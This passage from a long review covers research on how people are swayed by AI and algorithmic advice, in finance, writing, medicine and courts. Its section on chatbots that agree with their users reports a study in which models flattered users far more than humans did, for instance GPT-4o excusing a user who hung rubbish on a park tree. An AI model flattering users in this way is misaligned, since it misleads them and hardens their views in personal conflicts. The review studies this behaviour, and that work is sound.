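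"Dislike" may be too strong a word for what most of these people felt. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a poster by the same researchers (Musso, 2023), reports two experiments with 138 and 578 people, which may be among the three. In the first, the average preference was 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference. People gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, and the kind of adviser made no difference.

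People with strong preferences took more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. Musso (2024), a conference abstract covering the same number of people, goes too far in concluding that preference and advice-taking are independent. A strong preference for humans may protect people somewhat from being swayed by AI, but a mild one doesn't seem to.

The researchers didn't test whether the advice was accurate, so following it may have been sensible. The comparison between advisers also doesn't show that people were unaware that the advice had moved them. Someone can prefer a human adviser, get an AI, notice that its suggestion has changed her mind and be content with that. But the experiments do undermine the belief that general scepticism about AI makes a person hard to influence.

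Other experiments find that the two kinds of adviser differ in influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of right choices by more than 20 percentage points when it recommended the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it recommended the worse one. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also steered people towards it, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice.

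One fund provider was always cheaper overall, but this wasn't obvious, according to the researchers' press release (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Warning people about a bank's vested interest may not help much if they can't otherwise tell which fund is better.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found the opposite pattern, in which people rated the AI highly but did not detectably follow its advice. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Individual changes could have cancelled out if some advisers recommended giving more and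 others less, but people's high opinion of the chatbots was not a good guide to how much they changed the average donation.

### Influence that doesn't look like advice

An assistant that finishes people's sentences can change their opinions without appearing to give advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant had affected the opinions expressed in the posts, and it also shifted the opinions people reported as their own in a survey afterwards.

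A person who accepts AI suggestions while writing a post about social media still types most of it, chooses which suggested phrases to keep and can delete any of them, so she has good reason to feel like its author. But she may never have had a settled opinion to compare with the finished text. If she later tries to recall what she thinks about social media, she has the post she wrote as evidence.

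AI summaries of reviews are another example. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products. For each product, people read the seller's description, then either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, then whichever of the two they hadn't yet seen. After each stage they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict, so a summary might praise a camera's autofocus while the reviews criticised it.

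Both the AI summary and the reviews influenced people, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. Whichever source people read first anchored their judgment, but only the reviews could displace an opinion formed from the other source. When the two disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", but that slightly overstates the finding, because being helpful and being influential are different things. A shopper might rank the reviews higher for their detail while knowing that the summary had put her off the camera. Asking people how much each source changed their minds would have given better evidence.

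In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) studied people who repeatedly interacted with AI systems that exaggerated slight biases in human judgment. The people became more biased themselves, often without realising how much the AI was influencing them. Glickman and Sharot argue that this unawareness makes people more susceptible. That seems plausible, since people who think their judgment hasn't changed have no reason to correct it.

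### How a sense of control affects acceptance

Feeling in control can also make people more willing to use a machine. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could modify them, and that how much they could modify them made little difference. People who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process than those who had to use them unchanged, and more likely to think that the algorithm forecast better than they did.

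Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a student will finish in the 60th percentile. A forecaster thinks the 80th is more likely, but she may adjust the forecast by no more than two points. If she raises it to 62, she makes a real choice and uses all the control she has, but she changes the result very little. The weight of advice is still (62 − 80) / (60 − 80), or 0.9, which means the final forecast is 90% of the way from her own estimate to the algorithm's.

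This is not necessarily bad for her. The people who could modify the algorithm made better forecasts because they used it more and it forecast better than they did. People who favor deferring to algorithms could reasonably see letting users make small adjustments as a way to get them to accept good advice. But the same method would work equally well for an algorithm that served someone else's interests, unless people used the adjustments to find out how good it was.

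A control may make people more satisfied even if it doesn't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied people using a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change what it showed. (She is not the Vaccaro who pooled the experiments on people and AI.) People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether the settings worked or changed it at random. When the feed didn't show them what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

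Her team chose a situation where people would struggle to tell whether the controls worked. A broken thermostat would probably fool fewer people, because they would soon notice the cold. Someone who asks a feed for more posts by friends may get a few more by chance, and has no second feed to compare it with. A setting meant to make a chatbot "more critical" or "more cautious" would be similarly hard to check from a single answer.

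Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the controls on a real platform in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). It used data from volunteers to see whether YouTube kept recommending videos like the ones they had rejected. Even the most effective button prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations, far fewer than a person who pressed "Don't recommend channel" might expect. Many of the users Mozilla surveyed already doubted that the controls worked, so a button doesn't always create a feeling of control.

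Only the first of these studies shows that having some control over a machine's output made people more willing to follow it. Satisfaction with a feed is a different outcome, because someone who is happy with a feed may still ignore most of it. It is still a guess that a dummy setting would make people give more weight to a chatbot's advice.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

A person can also feel in charge of a conversation because the chatbot keeps agreeing with her. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng, of how often chatbots do this. The researchers put questions about personal matters to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models agreed with the user 49 per cent more often than humans did.

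One question came from a Reddit user who found no bins in a park and hung bags of rubbish on a tree at the entrance. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park. Newer models may flatter people more or less often, but this doesn't change how flattery affects them.

In one study, more than 2,400 people talked to chatbots that were either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic ones trusted them more, became more convinced that they were in the right in a conflict, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. Some of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic chatbots persuading people to apologise.

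A person who leads a chatbot into agreeing with her can still be influenced by its agreement. For example, she may not apologise to someone, though she might have done so the next day if she had talked to a blunt friend or to nobody. If anyone asked whether the chatbot had changed her opinion, she could truthfully say no. The weight of advice can't capture this influence either, because it is undefined when the advice matches what a person already thinks.

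Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior researcher, said that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and "more morally dogmatic". The study also found that people have trouble telling when a chatbot is being too agreeable. Both can be true, because knowing that chatbots tend to flatter is much easier than recognising flattery in a particular compliment that seems deserved.

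Sycophancy could also explain some of the false confidence people have after wrong advice. It can't explain all of it, though, because participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study became more confident about film details on which they often had no opinion for the AI to agree with.

### People misjudge human influence too

People seem to be bad at tracing the origins of their opinions in general, not only when a machine has influenced them. In the trolley experiment, the judgments people thought they would have made unaided also depended on the advice when it came from the moral adviser. Trouche's participants similarly mistook where a number had come from, favouring another person's estimate when they thought it was their own.

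The trolley experiment contains one hint that people recognise influence more readily when it comes from a moral adviser than from ChatGPT. People partly recognised the influence in only one comparison, which involved the moral adviser. The evidence of influence was also strongest in that comparison, so people may simply have had more to notice.

Even if people are equally blind to the influence of chatbots and of other people, chatbots may give them fewer chances to notice it. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier version of their article, Krügel and colleagues say that users probably can't be relied on to discover ChatGPT's inconsistency through repeated use. If a friend recommended the sacrifice one day and condemned it the next, people would probably ask why. Someone who asks a chatbot once sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect that slightly different wording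 would have produced the opposite one.

Surveys about AI's influence are also hard to interpret, because people have difficulty judging what influences them. In the HSBC survey reported by InvestmentNews, 57 per cent of affluent American investors said that they used AI for financial tasks, but only 7 per cent said that it was the most influential factor in their latest investment decision. For many of the rest, AI could still have been the second most influential factor, or have led them to the question they then took to a financial adviser. Rahman and colleagues cite another survey, in which nearly a third of Americans who had followed AI's financial advice said it had hurt their finances, though they could know that only if they knew how they would have done without it.

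Self-reports can still be informative. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on stocks, the group whose rankings moved further also felt more influenced, perhaps because people had ranked the stocks beforehand and could see what had changed. But this difference between groups doesn't show that anyone knew how many places the AI had moved a particular stock in their ranking.

### Measuring felt control and actual influence together

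Krügel and colleagues asked people what they would have decided unaided, but had no group without advice to compare their answers with. Cheung had such a group, but measured what people thought of their advisers, not how far they thought they had moved. Every participant in the stock experiment talked to an AI, so some who changed their ranking might have done so just from thinking again.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to decide without advice, with advice to go higher or with advice to go lower, and would attribute the same advice to an AI for some and a human for others. After deciding, everyone who had received advice would say how far the decision felt like their own and what figure they would have chosen without it. Two subtractions then give comparable measures:

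actual influence = average decision with advice − average decision without advice

recognised influence = average decision with advice − average supposed unaided decision

Suppose people with a bonus put an average of 40 per cent of it towards a loan when they decide alone, and 60 per cent after advice to go higher. If the advised group thinks it would have chosen 55 per cent without the advice, it recognises only 5 of the 20 points of influence and misses three-quarters of it. People in that group might say the decision was entirely their own despite this large mistake, but they could feel just as much in control if they correctly thought they would have chosen 40 per cent.

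Averages would hide individual errors if some people overestimated how far the advice moved them and others underestimated it. To measure each person's error, the experimenters would need an answer from before the person saw the advice, but giving one makes it easier to notice a change. They could ask only a random half of the participants for this first answer, then compare the halves to see whether giving it makes people more aware of the advice's influence or less open to it.

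To find out whether feeling in control increases influence, the experimenters would have to vary that feeling separately. They could give some people a setting that changes the adviser's manner, such as how cautious it sounds, but not its recommendations or reasons. If people with the setting felt more in control and moved further towards the same advice than people without it, the setting would have raised acceptance without giving them more say in the recommendation. If they also recognised less of the influence, that would be direct evidence that feeling in control can keep people from noticing who is leading.

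## Whether doctors follow wrong advice

Doctors have more reason to check a machine's advice than most volunteers in online experiments, because they have spent years learning to do the task without a machine and are responsible for what happens to the patient. People who think users follow machines too readily would still expect wrong advice to mislead doctors. Those who think resistance is the bigger problem would expect doctors, as experts, to reject a lot of good advice. Experiments on clinicians support both expectations, sometimes in the same group of people.

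### Radiologists with a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category each time, but the researchers had simulated it. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

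| Radiologists | After a right suggestion (%) | After a wrong suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). In it, Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence radiologists, particularly inexperienced ones, but was surprised that they affected even the most experienced.

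The radiologists never read the mammograms without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the suggestions. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the rest, radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a radiologist followed the AI, because the scale has several categories and the radiologist may have picked a different wrong one. The clearest sign that radiologists followed the AI is that inexperienced ones were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to go along with it when it suggested too high a category.

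All three groups also chose a wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms on which the AI's suggestion was right, so they weren't simply copying it. If they had copied every suggestion, they would have scored 70 per cent on the last 40 mammograms. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62 per cent, the moderately experienced 64 and the very experienced 71. The two less experienced groups therefore did worse than if they had always copied the AI, even though its wrong suggestions often misled them.

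### Counting the gains

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) first tested 259 Swedish GPs, trainee GPs and medical students without AI, so that they could measure the gains from advice as well as the errors. The participants judged whether each of 21 pictures showed an eardrum that was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Immediately afterwards they judged the same pictures in a different order, with a fictitious AI that was right about 18 of them.

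Accuracy rose from 64 to 75 per cent. The table breaks down all 5,439 pairs of answers.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

Participants corrected 784 answers with the AI's help and seem to have lost 174 right answers because of its mistakes, so they gained more than four for each one they lost. But they also left 746 answers wrong even though the AI offered the right one, so they would have done better to follow it more often.

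They were also not very good at telling when to follow the AI. When they had started out wrong and the AI was right, they took its answer 51 per cent of the time. When they had started out right and the AI was wrong, they ended up wrong 54 per cent of the time.

These figures are approximate, because the counts imply an accuracy with AI of 70 per cent, not the reported 75. The discrepancy comes from the pictures the AI got right. If all the missing right answers were cases where participants corrected a wrong answer after the AI's advice, they would have accepted about two-thirds of the right advice and been somewhat more selective than these figures imply.

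The AI also can't have caused every change. In 284 cases, participants apparently abandoned a correct answer that the AI had confirmed, though the counting error may be in that figure. They probably did so because people don't always judge a difficult picture the same way twice. A group that judged the pictures twice without AI would have shown how often that happens.

A larger American study found that biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy more than ordinary advice raised it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians nine written cases of patients in acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures,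 a tool would do more harm than good if more than about a fifth of its advice was biased.

### A pull that may not cause an error

Some medical judgments are estimates, and advice can shift an estimate without making it wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts separately from errors caused by wrong advice. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction. They counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. They defined anchoring as the influence of the AI's figure on the final estimate, whether or not it caused an error.

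Suppose 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, and any estimate within ten points counts as right. A pathologist estimates 42 per cent on her own, sees the AI's prediction of 54 and settles on 48. She has moved halfway towards the AI but is still right, so she shows anchoring but not automation bias. If the AI had predicted 70, moving halfway would have taken her to 56, which is wrong. The same degree of anchoring can therefore cause few errors or many, depending on how wrong the AI is.

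The pathologists' performance improved overall with the AI. The rate of automation bias was about 7 per cent, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent that earlier studies had found in other specialties. The AI's influence on the final estimates was much more noticeable, nearly as strong as that of the pathologists' own first estimates. When time was short, automation bias was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the AI's influence was stronger.

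It isn't clear that this pull is a bias, since moving halfway toward the advice is the best policy when the adviser and the person advised are about equally accurate. Some of the pull may also be coincidence, because a second look at an image would bring some estimates closer to the truth even without advice, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate.

A rate like this 7 per cent depends on which cases researchers include, so it may be less reassuring than it seems next to the mammogram results. Hedman's participants changed 174 right answers to wrong ones after the AI gave wrong advice. That is 3 per cent of all their answers, but 54 per cent of those that were right before the AI gave wrong advice.

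### Faulty advice from a language model

Training doctors to use AI critically doesn't seem to stop them from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

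About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Participants given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points. If the errors affected only the three of six cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

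The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course prevented any errors, though the course didn't prevent them all.

### Doctors who get too little from good advice

Doctors can also have access to a very accurate AI model and hardly benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which some physicians could use GPT-4 and others had only conventional resources. According to a review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on the cases by itself. Physicians with access to it scored 76 per cent, compared with 74 for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

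This doesn't prove that they rejected its advice. A chatbot answers the questions people ask it, so some physicians may not have shown it the whole case and may never have seen the diagnosis it would have given. Others may have seen it and preferred their own. Either way, they missed most of the potential gain even though the right answer was available.

Other researchers have found that people resisted advice that was clearly visible. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025) found that 223 dermatologists relied little on an AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. The dispatchers in Copenhagen also seem to have disregarded many alerts about cardiac arrests during real emergency calls.

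A doctor's responsibility for the decision could help explain this. If she has to justify a diagnosis to a patient or a court, she may prefer one whose reasons she knows. But responsibility could also make her more likely to follow the advice, because ignoring a warning that turned out to be right would be hard to defend. None of these experiments varied how much responsibility the doctors had, so they are better evidence about training than about responsibility.

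Doctors who often resist advice can also be misled by it. A doctor who accepts half of the advice that contradicts her, but can't tell right advice from wrong, will adopt many wrong answers and reject many right ones. Hedman's participants came close to that pattern. Telling such a doctor to trust the AI less would lead her to adopt fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones.

### Doubting the advice and accepting it anyway

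Sometimes people doubt wrong advice, but not enough to change their decision. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a pilot study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected an AI's recommendations on 21 written cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants rated their trust in each recommendation and then learned whether it was right.

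Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. Yet they accepted exactly half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones (112 of 680). A difference in trust of that size may not change a yes-or-no decision. If a nurse accepts any recommendation she trusts at 4 or above, she will still accept it when her trust falls from 5.5 to 4.7.

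The researchers didn't intend to test participants' own diagnostic skill and didn't have them diagnose the cases first, so some participants may have accepted wrong recommendations because they would have made the same mistakes themselves. Because of this, and because most participants were nurses, the acceptance rate may be a poor guide to how doctors behave.

Acting on a machine's advice can affect what doctors learn from feedback that should help them discover the machine is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately.

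The 105 physicians in the final sample, who averaged 13 years' experience, gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 per cent of those labelled low-sensitivity. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but on average they rated it 51 for the low-sensitivity patients and 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" ones.

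The physicians' own treatment choices could have produced this mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, because more of them got the drug. A physician who noticed only how many patients recovered would think the AI was right. She would also see only about three "highly sensitive" patients go untreated, too few to show how many would recover without the drug.

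Even a physician who kept perfect records might have had little reason to abandon the labels. With so few patients, chance could easily make the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups differ by 15 points, so the evidence that the groups responded equally was weak. The physicians' mistake in Vinas and colleagues' second experiment is harder to excuse, because the drug helped nobody and they still failed to realise that it was ineffective.

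### Why the results differ

Whether doctors follow wrong advice depends partly on how easily they can check it. If software marks a spot during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot. A suggested BI-RADS category is harder to check because the radiologist has to judge the whole mammogram again. In Sánchez's review, AI improved performance in well-defined detection tasks, but the only trial of open-ended diagnosis found no improvement.

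A doctor also has nothing specific to check when the AI fails to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median rate of detecting cancers fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI missed them, and the radiologists spent less time looking at those cases. Unless these cancers were harder to see, this supports the idea that people stop looking, which the experiments with pilots left open.

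The studies also differ in how often the advice is wrong. Hedman's AI was wrong on 14 per cent of the pictures, Dratsch's on 30 per cent of the later mammograms and Choudhury's on 52 per cent of the cases. When half the advice is wrong, rejecting it is bound to look safer than following it. But Choudhury's participants rejected only half of the wrong recommendations, along with 16 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, they would improve on a tool only if it was right less than about 75 per cent of the time.

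An AI that makes frequent errors in a study may also give people more reason to doubt it than one that makes a mistake once a month in a hospital. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers and students examined X-rays with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and their trust in it fell by the end.

Results also depend on whether doctors decide before they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. However, deciding first does not always stop people from following wrong advice. Hedman's participants had all judged every picture alone beforehand, and they still seem to have given up about half of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted.

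Senior doctors do better with wrong advice in most of these studies, but this can reflect greater knowledge as well as greater resistance. When Hedman's AI was wrong, the accuracy of physicians with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56 to 36 per cent, and that of medical students fell from 35 to 17. The experienced physicians did better largely because they were more accurate to begin with. They were also slightly more resistant, losing about 47 per cent of their right answers that the AI contradicted, compared with 55 per cent for the physicians with the least experience. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists may also have owed much of their advantage to knowledge.

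*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* provides better evidence of resistance. It compared readings with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only 7 of 30 with AI. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings both times. But the study had only nine readers, so one or two unusually stubborn experts could have produced this result.

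Small samples can make the effect of training look larger than it is. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when autism-detection software was wrong, trainees were right 0 per cent of the time and clinicians who had finished their training 67 per cent. These percentages fit only ten decisions in total, with trainees right in none of four and the trained clinicians right in four of six.

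### From simulated cases to patients

Researchers plant errors because they need enough of them to study, and this makes their experiments unlike ordinary practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) designed a study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, to find out how radiologists react when half the mammograms show cancer. In Swedish screening, radiologists detect cancer in about five or six of every thousand women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images will probably search harder, and believe an alarm more readily, than one who has seen a hundred normal images that morning.

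Written cases leave out other parts of the job. A doctor who doubts a recommendation in practice can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, so she might catch errors that she would accept in a vignette. She may also be tired or interrupted and miss errors she would otherwise catch. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to practice by having an AI make suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. A suggestion at that point could change which questions the physician asks, whereas a vignette gives everyone the same facts.

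Trials with real patients can show whether the gains from AI outweigh the errors. A Swedish trial, summarised by Sánchez, randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. In an interim analysis, the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

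If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign of harm. AI has also improved detection during colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8 per cent of patients with AI and 40.4 per cent without it. However, regular use may weaken doctors' ability to find growths unaided.

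These trials measured what doctors found, not how often a doctor changed her mind because of the AI. Radiologists in the Swedish trial could have followed some wrong advice and ignored some right advice, and still found more cancers overall. To measure how often each happens in practice, a hospital would need to record the doctor's judgment before she saw the AI's, then follow the patient long enough to learn which was right.

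## Whether judges and officials keep the decision

When a court or a benefits office adopts an algorithm, it usually keeps a person involved in the decision, and the law often treats that person as the main protection for whoever the decision affects. The protection is weak if the person approves nearly all of the algorithm's suggestions or overrules them for bad reasons.

### What a judge receives

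A risk score predicts how someone will behave, based on what people with similar records did. A pretrial score estimates whether a person who has just been arrested will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. A sentencing score estimates whether a convicted person will offend again.

Most of these scores are simple sums, which Stevenson and Doleac (2019) call weighted checklists in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Developers search old court and police records for facts that were associated with later offending, such as earlier convictions, and give each fact a number of points. The judge usually sees a category or a recommendation, along with or instead of the total.

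The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A formula then combines these with local considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing.

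### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested this tool on real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court employees calculated the assessment for everyone, but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

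In the first year's 1,891 cases, judges ordered a signature bond in 705 of the 948 with a printout and 705 of the 943 without one. Imai and colleagues concluded that the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

But overall rates can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) sorted a slightly updated version of the same data by the tool's recommendation. Their counts give the following shares of people from whom judges demanded cash bail.

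| Tool's recommendation | Judge had no printout | Judge had the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

With the printout, judges demanded bail more often in cases where the tool recommended it and less often where it didn't, and the overall rate hardly changed. Agreement with the tool rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. Without the printout, judges disagreed with the tool in 30.1 per cent of cases, so seeing the recommendation changed about a fifth of such decisions (5.6/30.1), assuming that it never led a judge to decide against the tool when they would otherwise have agreed with it.

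It is harder to tell whether the changes were improvements. If a judge demands bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of the problem, because the two groups should contain the same share of people who would have turned up in court. If fewer of those people got a signature bond in one group, more of them must have faced needless bail.

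People who got a signature bond and turned up made up 51.1 per cent of cases with the printout and 51.6 per cent without it, so needless bail rose by about 0.6 points (calculated before rounding). People who got a signature bond and missed court made up 23.3 per cent with the printout and 23.1 per cent without it. Together, the two kinds of mistake rose by about 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, though a trial of this size could miss a real gain or loss of several points.

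They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It would have made more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have behaved well. The tool recommended bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges required it in 25 per cent. The comparison treats needless bail as being as bad as a violent crime, so people who consider the crime much worse might prefer the tool's harsher recommendations.

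The same court handled cases with and without the printout, so judges may have carried habits from one kind of case to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Wisconsin data to simulate judges who respond to a tool in different ways, and examines how much these responses could distort the estimated effect.

### Sentencing in Virginia

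In Virginia, a recommendation had a clear effect on sentences. The state wanted to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, and from July 2002 its courts used a score to identify those least likely to commit another felony. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets for the score. The judge saw a cover page with the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines and, just below it, a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which was ticked if the defendant scored below a cutoff.

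Defendants just below and just above the cutoff differ very little apart from the tick. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants who just qualified for the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, fewer than half of all defendants with a tick were diverted. Prosecutors, who negotiated many of the sentences, had some of the discretion.

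Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as riskier, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had fully complied.

These judges kept the decision in a fairly strong sense, because they were pursuing an aim the score didn't measure. That aim also limited what the score could achieve. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders and no robust evidence of less reoffending, and judges seemed to use the score less over time. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for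 young people.

### When judges overrule

The Virginia judges had a reason beyond prediction to disagree with the score. Judges' decisions to overrule a score are easier to assess when their only task is to predict. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The judges usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained the scores and the recommendation, along with facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns.

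Judges released 54 per cent of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing. The recommendation still influenced the judges. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from "release" to "detain".

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she predicts it well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 people out of 100, they compared the misconduct among those 80 with that expected among the 80 with the lowest scores. She would have detained some of the 80 lowest scorers, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from judges who released nearly everyone with those scores, which works because the court assigned cases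 to judges almost at random.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Overruling the algorithm helps only when judges correct more of its answers than they spoil, and only a tenth of them did so. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random which answers to overrule.

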